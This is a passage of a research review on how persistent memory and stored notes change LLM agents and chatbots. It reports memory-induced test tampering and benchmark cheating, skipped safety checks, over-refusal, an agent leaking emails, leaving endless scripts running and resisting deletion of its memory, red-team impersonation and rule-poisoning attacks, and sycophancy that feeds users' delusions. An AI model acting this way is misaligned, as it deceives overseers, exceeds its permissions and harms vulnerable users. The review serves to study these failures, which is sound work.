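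Part of the increase in unsafe responses came from agents learning to format their output correctly. Annotators examined cases in which stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some of them, the agent had previously failed because it got the output format wrong, and the stored lessons fixed this. This was the main cause in 38.9 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household tests. In these cases, memory seems to have made the agent better at completing tasks in general, including harmful ones, and its caution may not have changed.

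A deployed agent will also receive some harmful requests, and its memory will record how it handled them. Zhao and colleagues therefore mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience and controlled which outcomes the system stored. When it stored successful completions of these tasks, the agents later carried out more harmful requests. When it stored refusals, they carried out fewer, but they also completed fewer harmless tasks, which suggests that they had overgeneralised from the refusals and begun to decline too much (*over-refusal*). In the household tests, storing a mixture of completions and refusals produced results roughly in between.

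### The refund at round 60

The increases described so far were mostly gradual, but a single event might also change an agent abruptly. In the best-known example, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated a Qwen2.5-72B customer service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. The agent's rate of unsafe answers stayed stable for most of the first 60 rounds and then jumped.

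The logs contained a possible reason. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating for it. Afterwards it seemed to follow a rule that refunds earn good ratings.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one run and ten queries at a time, so each query moves the rate by ten percentage points. Deleting the refund from a snapshot at round 60 and repeating the queries would test it directly. Repeating the whole simulation would show whether such jumps are common. The smooth curves in the other studies don't rule out sudden jumps, because an average over many questions can rise gradually even if the answer to each question changes all at once.

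Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B before and after it completed three rounds of ordinary software repairs and distilled strategies from them. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before the repairs and 54.4 per cent afterwards, with the strategies in its prompt. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, because many of the requests it no longer refused still produced no working harmful code. Shao and colleagues did not test an equally long prompt without the strategies, so their experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of the strategies' content than Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

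Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make an independent decision raised its refusal rate to 66.9 per cent and lowered the success rate of harmful requests to 13.1 per cent. The agent could therefore still refuse, and part of the change depended on how the prompt presented the memories.

Shao and colleagues also report much higher figures for seven leading models of the time, which gave unsafe answers in an average of 71.8 per cent of cases with memory and in none without it. In one case, a medical agent whose memory favoured reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. These results show that a misleading record can make an otherwise safe model give unsafe answers. But the researchers wrote the 40 histories by hand, so the results do not show how often ordinary work would produce such a record.

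### Do later models avoid the problem?

All the models in these studies now have successors, which may handle their notes better. The newest models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Shao and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in Zhao and colleagues' study, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' OpenClaw tests.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Each model first did a small coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the model wrote a note about the session. In a fresh session, the researchers then gave the model a simulated high-stakes task, such as making a large payment, where investigating would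 reveal a reason to stop. They compared how it behaved with no memory of the chore, with the full transcript, and with its own note.

Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took the unsafe action in fewer than 1 per cent of episodes. With the full transcript, they took it in 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the model and the set of tasks. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 took it in 66 to 81 per cent and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 per cent. The transcript contained everything the user had said, so the higher rates with notes came from how the models had summarised it. Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Across five models, a judge rated 93 per cent of the notes as broader than the instruction they were based on.

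In Liang and colleagues' second set of tasks, the agent could discover the problem by running a check itself, without bothering anyone, and the notes made it skip that check too. This partly answers the objection that the agents were only following the user's request to stop checking. The rate with a full transcript is well above zero, so preserving the original context helps but isn't a complete solution.

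The effect also appeared in programming. In one experiment, the models repaired outdated tests for correct code and wrote notes on how to do it. Later they were given a correct test that had caught a fault in a security feature. Sonnet 5 sometimes altered this test so that it no longer detected the fault. It did so in 82.3 per cent of episodes when it had its notes, compared with 0.8 per cent when it had transcripts and 3.2 per cent when it had no memory.

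On ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass the tests only by violating the specification, the same kind of notes raised cheating by different amounts:

| Model | Increase in cheating with notes (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 |

Within the Sonnet and Opus lines, the newer model was affected more. Opus 4.8 rose from 29 to 74 per cent. Fable 5, the strongest of the five, barely changed, but this does not show that the problem disappears with enough capability, because memory did affect Fable 5 elsewhere. After conversations with users who had suffered from careless feedback, its notes led it to claim flaws in 53.9 per cent of sound arguments. Without memory, no model did this in more than 4 per cent of cases.

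Memory doesn't always make agents more compliant or more eager to act. In that last result, notes about a need for rigour made the models too critical, and stored refusals similarly made Zhao and colleagues' agents decline too often. In both cases, the agents applied a lesson outside the situation it came from. How often this happens in everyday use is unknown, because Liang and colleagues designed their scenarios to expose such failures and mostly tested models from one company.

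### Did the agents acquire new goals?

Some of Liang and colleagues' results come close to showing that agents acquired a new goal. In one variation, the user said only "you should prioritize speed here". A judge classified between 77 and 99 per cent of the resulting notes, depending on the model, as stating a standing goal, and only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to the task at hand. Agents with these notes later skipped safety checks on unrelated work. In a limited sense, they were pursuing a general goal of speed that no one had specified.

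Even so, each of these goals came from the model reading too much into one sentence from a user, and the refund rule came from a customer's rating. These patterns can still count as emergent in the sense defined earlier, and they are strong evidence that stored experience can cause an unchanged model to behave differently. But they concern how readily an agent acts, checks its work or finds fault. The experiments did not measure whether an agent had formed a lasting identity, and because researchers chose every task, an agent could not take up a project of its own.

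## What do agents do when they keep files and choose their own work?

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models of the time three times each to see what an agent does when nobody gives it a task. Whenever the agent finished a reply, the harness restarted it, beginning a new *cycle*. Each run lasted ten cycles. The agent could store text under labels in a small database and read, search or delete it. It could also message a human operator, who answered but did not start conversations. It could not run code or act on the outside world. In the prompt, Szeider told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted.

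Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs the agent set itself a project and worked through it, in four it experimented on itself, and in seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
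| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Number of runs showing each pattern.*

In one of the o3 runs, the agent began by planning a knowledge base and chose ant colonies as its first topic. Ants find short routes by following scent trails, and programmers use a version of this method to search for good routes through networks. By the fifth cycle the agent had proposed a second, repellent scent to mark bad routes and had written out the method step by step. It then analysed a simple case with two routes. In cycles 8 and 9 it planned a test and wrote a program for it. It couldn't run the program, so in the last cycle it traced the steps in text, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

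In a Gemini run, the agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability. Instead it started by reading its stored description of itself, and it called the failed prediction an "exciting discovery".

### Memory, model or prompt?

GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 each showed a single pattern across its three runs. If every run's pattern had been drawn at random, at the overall rates, each model would have had about a 13 per cent chance of doing this, and fewer than one of the six models would be expected to do so. This suggests that the patterns came mainly from the models' training. If they had grown out of early accidents, as in the illustration with two notes, runs of the same model should have differed more often. The researcher's settings also made the models' output less random than usual, which may explain some of the consistency, although Grok 4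 had the least random setting and still showed all three patterns.

The prompt supplied some of the subject matter. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and stated that the agent existed in cycles, that its memories persisted, and that its last reply in each cycle was a private note to itself. This unusual situation was an obvious subject for a model that had read so much about it and had little else to examine.

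The operator also supplied some of the agents' themes. In the Gemini run, the operator said the purpose was to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free to follow its interests, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. In one Opus run, the operator remarked that their exchange was not an infinite game "since I'm mortal", and the agent ended by reflecting on how finitude creates meaning. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, which wrote only about themselves, sent the operator about eight messages per run, compared with about two for GPT-5 and fewer than one for o3.

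Every run had memory, so the experiment can't show what memory contributed. The harness also gave the agent its full message history at the start of every cycle, so the agent would have seen its past even with an empty database. Ten such cycles resemble one long conversation in which the user keeps typing "continue", and a model might well produce the same projects and philosophy in a single session.

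The philosophical runs also provide little evidence about whether the agents had experiences. Szeider asked each model to take over each run's history and rate its own level of experience from 1 to 10. One model could give a 1 for the same history that another gave a 9.

### Later experiments without a task

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, used almost the same instruction, "Do what you want", and the agents were mostly inactive. They gave ten models folders of invented records from four public services, such as a city's budget consultation. Each run lasted up to 50 turns and carried nothing over from earlier runs. Under this and two other open-ended prompts, 80.3 per cent of runs reached the limit without the agent writing a file. Agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs but produced something or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. In about a third of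 runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, although the harness gave it no way to ask for one.

Most of these models were small or old, so the figures are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 would do. But Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both studies, and its behaviour depended heavily on what it found around it. In Szeider's harness, it experimented on itself or wrote philosophy. Among the public records, it typically read each file once, wrote one summary and stopped. It produced something in 32.2 per cent of those runs, compared with 10.7 per cent in a nearly empty folder.

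Across all ten models, the records made little difference to how often agents produced something (18.7 per cent with them, 16.0 per cent without), because some models became more productive and others less. The models differed far more from one another. Gemma 3 12B never produced anything from the records, while Apertus 8B did so in 90 per cent of runs, though more than half of its runs yielded only boilerplate. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) suggests one way training can make a model less active. After reinforcement learning on set tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B discovered 18.8 per cent of its surroundings without instructions, down from 28.5 per cent.

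*Is this machine playing?* (2026) is the closest repetition with a 2026 model and lasting memory. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues ran 13 agents on Claude Opus 4.7, each alone for 30 hours on a simulated island with hills, twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. Every hour the harness cleared the conversation and restored the island, but kept the agent's notes and programs. The agents climbed, built towers, bowled with the rock and tested the island's physics. Many runs included the same activities, but in different mixtures. Eight agents reached the highest peak. Another never climbed onto a platform, and laid out a figure in blocks on the ground every hour for 25 hours in a row.

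That agent's habit depended on its notes, because it had no other way to avoid repeating itself. At the start of each hour, it read its list of earlier figures and chose one not on it, such as a butterfly or an anchor.

Cloos and colleagues also compared agents with and without stored experience, but they measured skill, not choice of activity. They gave 13 experienced agents and 13 agents with blank memories the same four goals, with an hour for each. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest peak, compared with 3.5 for the others. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the others. The groups did about equally well on a third goal, building the tallest single tower.

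Editing the notes showed that these skills were stored in them. Almost all the agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra blocks. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's notes, its average number of towers fell from six to two, but its scores on the other goals did not change. Another agent had wrongly recorded that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them. After the researchers deleted this claim, the agent built taller towers.

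It is less clear whether the notes also shaped what the agents chose to do, because none of the free runs wiped the notes every hour. The first hour of each run started with blank notes, so thirty separate first hours would make a suitable control. If the agent drew figures in most of them, memory would explain less of its long series of figures than it seems to.

Here, too, the instructions encouraged activity. The persona file described the agent as naturally curious and easily bored, and whenever the agent stopped, the harness sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Five more agents ran without the persona file, but they also had a shorter prompt, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the file's effect. Even with encouragement, the agents fell into idle loops after a few hours unless the harness reset the conversation.

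In early trials, before the researchers sealed off the agents' computers, some agents worked out from the folder names that they were in an experiment and began writing reflective notes about what it was testing. The introspection in Szeider's runs may similarly have come from a setting that offered little except the experiment itself. Kozachek and Srivastava's results count somewhat against this, since reflective turns were more common when the folder contained records (2.91 per run, compared with 1.97 without them).

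### What writable files add

A remembered fact affects an agent only if the harness retrieves it and the model acts on it. Files can have an effect in other ways.

An agent that edits its checklist or schedules a job writes part of a later session's prompt and can decide when that session runs. It can also save a program, which carries out the same steps each time the agent starts it. On the island, one agent wrote a script that arranged blocks into a Christmas tree, and others saved small programs for listing nearby objects. By contrast, the AI Village agent that sent duplicate messages had a rule against doing so in its memory, but the rule worked only when the model followed it.

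Changing the persona file has a broader effect than adding an ordinary note. The harness includes this file in every session, so the agent always sees the change without having to retrieve it. The change then influences everything the agent writes, including its next edit to the file.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) adapted OpenClaw to run six agents for about twelve weeks, each with a budget for its own running costs and no assigned task. At first the harness woke one agent every five minutes, and it spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent chose the name sami and rewrote its persona file around a message to "the next self who wakes up".

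Masumori and colleagues take this as evidence that a threat to an agent's continued running can reorganise how it describes itself. But sami may have elaborated on the waking metaphor already in OpenClaw's standard persona file. The researchers could test this by giving the original file to several copies of the model, some with the record of the costly nights and some without, and comparing how they revise it.

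The agents later took on a lot of work that nobody had assigned. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Sami wrote essays and collected them in a book, which a stranger bought for $5. The share of chat messages that agents sent when nobody else had written recently also rose steeply.

However, the rise followed a change in the agents' instructions. Masumori and colleagues removed text from OpenClaw's default prompt stating that the agents had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. They described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world", and changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" in the agents' transcripts to "Self" and "Other". They acknowledge that they cannot separate emergent behaviour from the effects of this reframing. They also kept adding processes and tools during the run, often at the agents' request.

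The agents' self-directed writing also became easier to tell apart. A computer-based measure of this rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above its starting level. The same measure stayed near zero for their chat messages to one another. Accumulated memory or the changes to the software could explain the increase. The agents ran on several different models, but that alone can't explain why the difference grew over time.

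An agent's files and other products can also reach other readers. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) includes leaving permanent artifacts in the environment among the things that make an agent more than a tool. If an agent publishes a web page or leaves a file on a shared server, another agent may act on it even after someone has erased the first agent's memory.

### Six agents with email and a command line

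In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for about two weeks in *Agents of Chaos*. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of a command line. Each agent could change any file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them fail, although OpenClaw advises against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. The aim was to find out which failures are possible, so the results do not show how common they are.

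The agents did very little without prompting. They almost never used their checklists and scheduled jobs to pursue goals from one session to the next. Instead, they asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act independently. Shapira and colleagues report that the agents needed a lot of help to set up email, which Bau Lab's earlier account had credited them with doing themselves. An agent called Ash could not finish registering for an account, so the researchers stepped in, and they then needed a second AI system to help them find a mail program that Ash could use.

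When people did give the agents work, its effects could continue after the conversation ended. A researcher asked Ash to record the time of its last check in a file and to watch whether the file went out of date. Ash wrote two scripts that would run forever and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems but left the scripts running. Erasing Ash's memory would not have stopped the scripts and might have made them harder to find.

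Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit it, and later versions contained harmful rules. When the researcher reminded Ash to follow the constitution, Ash refused about half the time, but gave in after the researcher reworded the rules. Ash removed people from the server and tried to persuade another agent to shut down. It also shared the link with a different agent without being asked.

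The link gave an outsider lasting influence over text that Ash treated as its own rules. It's unclear how much helping to write the rules contributed to Ash's compliance, because the researchers did not test the same rules on an agent that had no part in writing them.

In another case, too little information carried over between channels. Ash caught a researcher posing as its owner because the account's ID number was wrong. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the attempt and accepted the same impostor. It then overwrote its own memory and persona files on the impostor's instructions, and the damage affected every later session.

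Ash had published a researcher's name, and the researcher demanded larger and larger amends. Ash deleted several researchers' names from its memory and agreed to leave the server, but it refused to delete the whole memory file, because it would then "cease existing as a coherent agent". As with sami, this idea may have come from the standard persona file rather than from an attachment to identity. Deleting the names from memory did not remove them from the current conversation, and Ash soon revealed that it knew who the researcher was.

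### Which failures needed persistence?

Some failures in the study could have happened in a single session with the same tools. For example, Ash gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that were unrelated to that person. This happened in a new channel, where Ash did not remember their earlier conversation until the researcher pasted it in. A remembered relationship therefore can't explain why Ash complied.

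| What happened | What had to last beyond the session |
|---|---|
| Ash handed over other people's emails | Nothing |
| An agent called Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number, then shared the full email containing it | Nothing |
| Ash disabled its own email program to protect a researcher's secret | Nothing, though the damage lasted |
| Ash left two endless scripts running | The scripts |
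| Two agents, Doug and Mira, kept ever-growing files of their conversations with a researcher | The files |
| Ash followed rules that a researcher had changed | The link in its memory |
| Ash accepted an impostor it had already caught | Nothing; a record of the first attempt might have prevented it |

This classification comes from reading descriptions of the cases, which is weaker evidence than rerunning each case without the memory. A rerun might show that something in Ash's notes had made it more willing to share emails.

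An agent's good behaviour can also depend on whether it saves what it learns. A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Later, after their owner reminded them to check their email, both agents posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug warned Mira that the researcher was using a series of small requests to probe their file systems. Mira agreed, calling it a "lesson learned", and said it would stop complying with such requests. Shapira and colleagues could not find this new policy in Mira's memory files. Mira would therefore start its next session without the lesson unless the harness put that conversation back into the prompt.

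## What does a long relationship with a person change?

Unlike the testers in *Agents of Chaos*, most people who talk to the same chatbot for months are not trying to make it fail.

Information about a long relationship can reach the model in several ways. In a *long conversation*, the model receives the transcript, including its own earlier replies. A *stored profile* is a short list of facts about the user, such as "vegetarian, worried about work", which the software adds to each new chat. With *recalled shared history*, the software retrieves particular episodes, such as an argument from March. Only the profile and the recalled episodes carry information between sessions. Commercial chatbots often combine all three, so a user who notices a change can't tell which one caused it.

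### What one long conversation can do

Within a single conversation, even a model without persistent memory can change its stated opinions, drop its usual manner, take on a name and go along with a delusion.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had each one debate another model, and then asked again. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9 per cent. Reading had smaller effects, with Grok 4 shifting on 27.2 per cent of political questions after reading long political texts, and GPT-5 on 13.5 per cent. The debates show how much a conversation can change a model's stated position, but the other model was trying to persuade it, which most users aren't. It also isn't always a fault for a model to change its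 position after a good argument.

A conversation can also move a model away from the helpful assistant character that its developers trained it to have. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while it played up to 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant, and while it behaved normally. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, the Assistant Axis:

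$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

The further a reply's activity lies along $v$, the more the model is behaving like its usual self.

The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one example, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them, "You're touching the edges of something real".

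The user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply well, explaining 53 to 77 per cent of the variation, but it poorly predicted how far that reply would move from the previous one. So the drift seems to depend mostly on what the user currently asks for. In one conversation, a series of practical questions brought Qwen back from a criminal role to its normal character. This makes the drift look less like a growing bond, although the earlier conversation also influences what the user asks next.

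*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, many of them newer, on a real coding session with 1,242 user turns. The researchers froze the session at 12 points and asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to an assistant's usual reserve. For 17 of the models, the score was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after meaningless filler of the same length. For example, a model that would normally deny having preferences might choose Python after the real session.

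This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models in character, because they measured activity during the coding, whereas Ding, Yu and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards.

In a larger set of 57 sessions, the shift was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Replacing earlier messages with a summary, which happened 169 times, made almost no difference. Transcripts from unrelated sessions produced a similar shift, so it didn't depend on the model's history with one person. The size of the shift is uncertain, because even the direction of the average change differed between five judge models. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly shifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

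### Delusions in long conversations

A longer conversation history can make a model's replies to a deluded user either riskier or safer. For *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) created a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher played Lee, a withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. They sent the same test messages to five models after no history, the first 50 turns or the whole conversation. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average risk in GPT-4o's replies was 0.77 with no history, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after the whole conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer as the history grew. They had more evidence that Lee was unwell, and often used the established relationship to steer him towards help.

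Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user who was slowly becoming psychotic. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 began to treat the messages as signs of illness by day 6. Claude Opus 4.1 did so only on day 21, and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did. The two GPT-5.1 models recognised the problem but, unlike some others, never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. Each model had only one conversation, so some of these dates could be due to chance.

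Length has a similar effect in real conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of the chat histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. With 350 earlier messages added, models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1 per cent of the time, up from 30.0 per cent. The test used no memory system, so the longer transcript was enough to cause the increase.

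### What a stored profile adds

A profile contains much less text than a long conversation, but it can have a larger effect on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user against the evidence. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 US college students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

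| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context (%) | Change with full conversation (points) | Change with profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | no clear change | no clear change |

The researchers extracted each profile from the same student's conversation, so it contained no extra information. But it came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student.

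Some of the increase in sycophancy had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated conversations from a public dataset raised it by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. But *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared personal details with neutral text of similar length in a Qwen model and attributed the effect to the personal details. The relative effects of personal information and unrelated text may therefore differ between models.

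Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested commercial memory systems directly. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief and an assistant responds. Then they asked a model a question on which that belief would lead to the wrong answer. The model saw no history, the full transcript, or only what one of three memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had kept. They measured sycophancy as

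$$P(y=y^{*}\mid y^{0}=\hat y)$$

where $y$ is the model's answer, $y^{*}$ is the wrong answer that the user's belief favours, $y^{0}$ is the model's answer with no history, and $\hat y$ is the correct answer. The measure counts only questions that the model gets right on its own, so it leaves out mistakes the model would have made anyway.

On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's side in 5.7 per cent of cases with the transcript, 18.1 per cent with Zep, 34.3 per cent with MemOS and 41.2 per cent with Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.6 per cent of cases with the transcript and 40.2 per cent with Mem0. The effect was much smaller for science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 switched in less than 4 per cent of cases with every system.

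On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of only 47 tokens, or about 35 words. Bensal and colleagues attribute the sycophancy to what was left out, as the memory systems tended to save the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection. Making the assistant more critical in the original conversation lowered Zep's sycophancy rate on moral questions from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent but barely changed Mem0's (43.7 to 42.1). When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9 per cent. The wording that introduced the memories also raised sycophancy, but less than their content did.

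The notes that Liang and colleagues' agents wrote had lost the limits on a user's remark in much the same way.

The researchers chose dilemmas with broad agreement about the right action, and the models had picked that action unaided, which weakens the defence that a model should give some weight to a user's moral views. Stored beliefs can also help. When the user was right and the model had initially been wrong, memory led the model to the correct answer in 72 to 87 per cent of the moral cases. Discarding all memories would lose this benefit, so *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell when to use a memory.

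### What recalled history adds

There is less evidence about remembered episodes. The longer studies of companion chatbots mostly measured how people felt, and did not compare a chatbot that remembered them with one that didn't. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), participants talked to a chatbot once a week for a month, and the researchers put the earlier chat logs into its prompt. This design resembles a real relationship, but it can't separate the effect of the logs from the effect of repeated meetings. A four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, summarised in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), examined voice, text and types of conversation, but not memory.

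Repeated contact doesn't always make people more attached. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 118 people had seven short conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. They liked it less over time and told it less about themselves. By contrast, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 331 people twice over five weeks and found that the number describing some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. But the analysis included only people who were still using chatbots at the second survey, and those who lose interest are likely to stop.

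A chatbot that recalls past conversations can bring them up later, even when the user doesn't want it to. Participants in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) described both successful continuity between conversations and unwanted reminders of their past, and Futurism's *Mirror Mirror* reports complaints that ChatGPT's memory made it fixate on personal details. It is unclear whether recalled episodes also make a model more agreeable than a profile alone does.

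### How the person and the memory can reinforce each other

When a memory system keeps a trace of how a person reacts to a model's replies, later replies fit that person more closely. Suppose a user describes a theory of physics to a chatbot. The user answers a sceptical reply curtly, but responds to an enthusiastic one with thanks and three more questions. The memory system then records that the user "values being taken seriously as an original thinker". The next session starts with that note, so the model is more likely to be enthusiastic from the beginning, and the user shares bolder ideas in response.

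There is some evidence for each step. Nicholls and colleagues cite chat logs in which users expressed affection or called the chatbot sentient. The chatbot often responded in kind, and the conversations then went on much longer. Bensal and colleagues showed that memory can preserve a user's claim without the objection to it, and Jain and colleagues showed that a profile can make replies more agreeable. A persistent agent can also write the user's claim into its own files. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether an agent saves such claims in places such as its profile of the user or its stored skills.

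None of these experiments tested the full feedback loop between user and chatbot. Moore, Nicholls and Sterna and their colleagues all used messages fixed in advance, so that every model faced the same test. The simulated user therefore couldn't become more convinced after a flattering reply. *AI Psychosis* (2026) comes closer to testing the full loop. Delusion-related language in later turns fell substantially when the chatbot's replies took account of how delusional the user's language already seemed.

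A chatbot can keep reinforcing a user's belief without having memory, because the user remembers. PPC Land describes simulations in which a chatbot chose its replies to validate a user, who updated their beliefs after each reply. About half of the simulated users became deluded when the chatbot always flattered them, but far fewer did if they allowed for the possibility of flattery. A real user can carry a growing belief from one chat to the next by explaining it again each time. Stored memory makes the explanation unnecessary, which removes a chance that a model without the history might question the belief.

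### Chatbots with lasting names

From 2025, users described chatbots that had taken a name, declared themselves conscious or professed love. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) lists three common themes in the reported cases: a spiritual awakening, a sentient or godlike AI, and a romance that the user believes is mutual. Nicholls and colleagues also describe online "spiral" communities, with estimated memberships in the thousands, that treat chatbots' writing on these themes as revelation.

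A persona of this kind can form in one conversation. During its 116 turns with Lee, GPT-5 Instant adopted the name Anima and claimed to have an emerging consciousness. GPT-4o had denied having emotions or consciousness when it didn't have the transcript, but after Nicholls and colleagues gave it the transcript, it called itself "an emergent mind" and continued the character that GPT-5 Instant had developed.

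A model may take on a persona even without a transcript of earlier conversations. When a user with no history declared love to Grok 4.1 Fast, it replied that it had no feelings. In an exploratory variation, the researchers added the name Anima and a reference to shared discoveries, and Grok answered, "Anima here—your Anima, always". A memory store could hold those two details and bring the persona back in every new chat, so memory may matter more for keeping a persona going than for creating it. The model also has to accept the role. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) records a model that told a user it was neither "Johnny" nor their soulmate.

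It is hard to tell how much memory features contributed to the real cases. Nicholls and colleagues argue that delusions involving AI could not have taken their present form without long, continuous relationships, which larger context windows and persistent memory made possible. But they note that reports of delusions linked to GPT-4o were infrequent until about a year after its release, when updates had made it more flattering.

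Moore and colleagues' replays don't settle the question either. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour in 50.3 per cent of its new replies, compared with 86.2 per cent of the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. The original chatbot may have had memories of other conversations that the replay lacked. However, the researchers chose these passages because the original replies were harmful, so new replies would probably have been milder even with the same memories. Replaying the passages with and without each user's stored memories would separate these explanations.

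The same kind of selection affects the public accounts, because people share strange or alarming conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each and collected raters' comments. One rater wrote that GPT-4o began "feeding into the user's delusions" about halfway through. Another praised GPT-4o for calming the user and recommending outside help. A journalist or a worried relative would be much more likely to pass on the first conversation.

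Rare cases can still involve many people. Nicholls and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million users, that would be about 630,000 people a week. Some of them would have had these symptoms without a chatbot, and the estimate doesn't separate users by whether they had memory switched on or off.

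## What changes when agents that remember each other interact?

When two agents meet repeatedly, each remembers what the other did, and its next action becomes part of the other's memory. The feedback loop described earlier for a single agent's notes can then run through a whole group. This is easier to study in laboratory games than in real conversations, because researchers can control how many past meetings each agent sees and run the same group many times.

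### A game with zero to three remembered encounters

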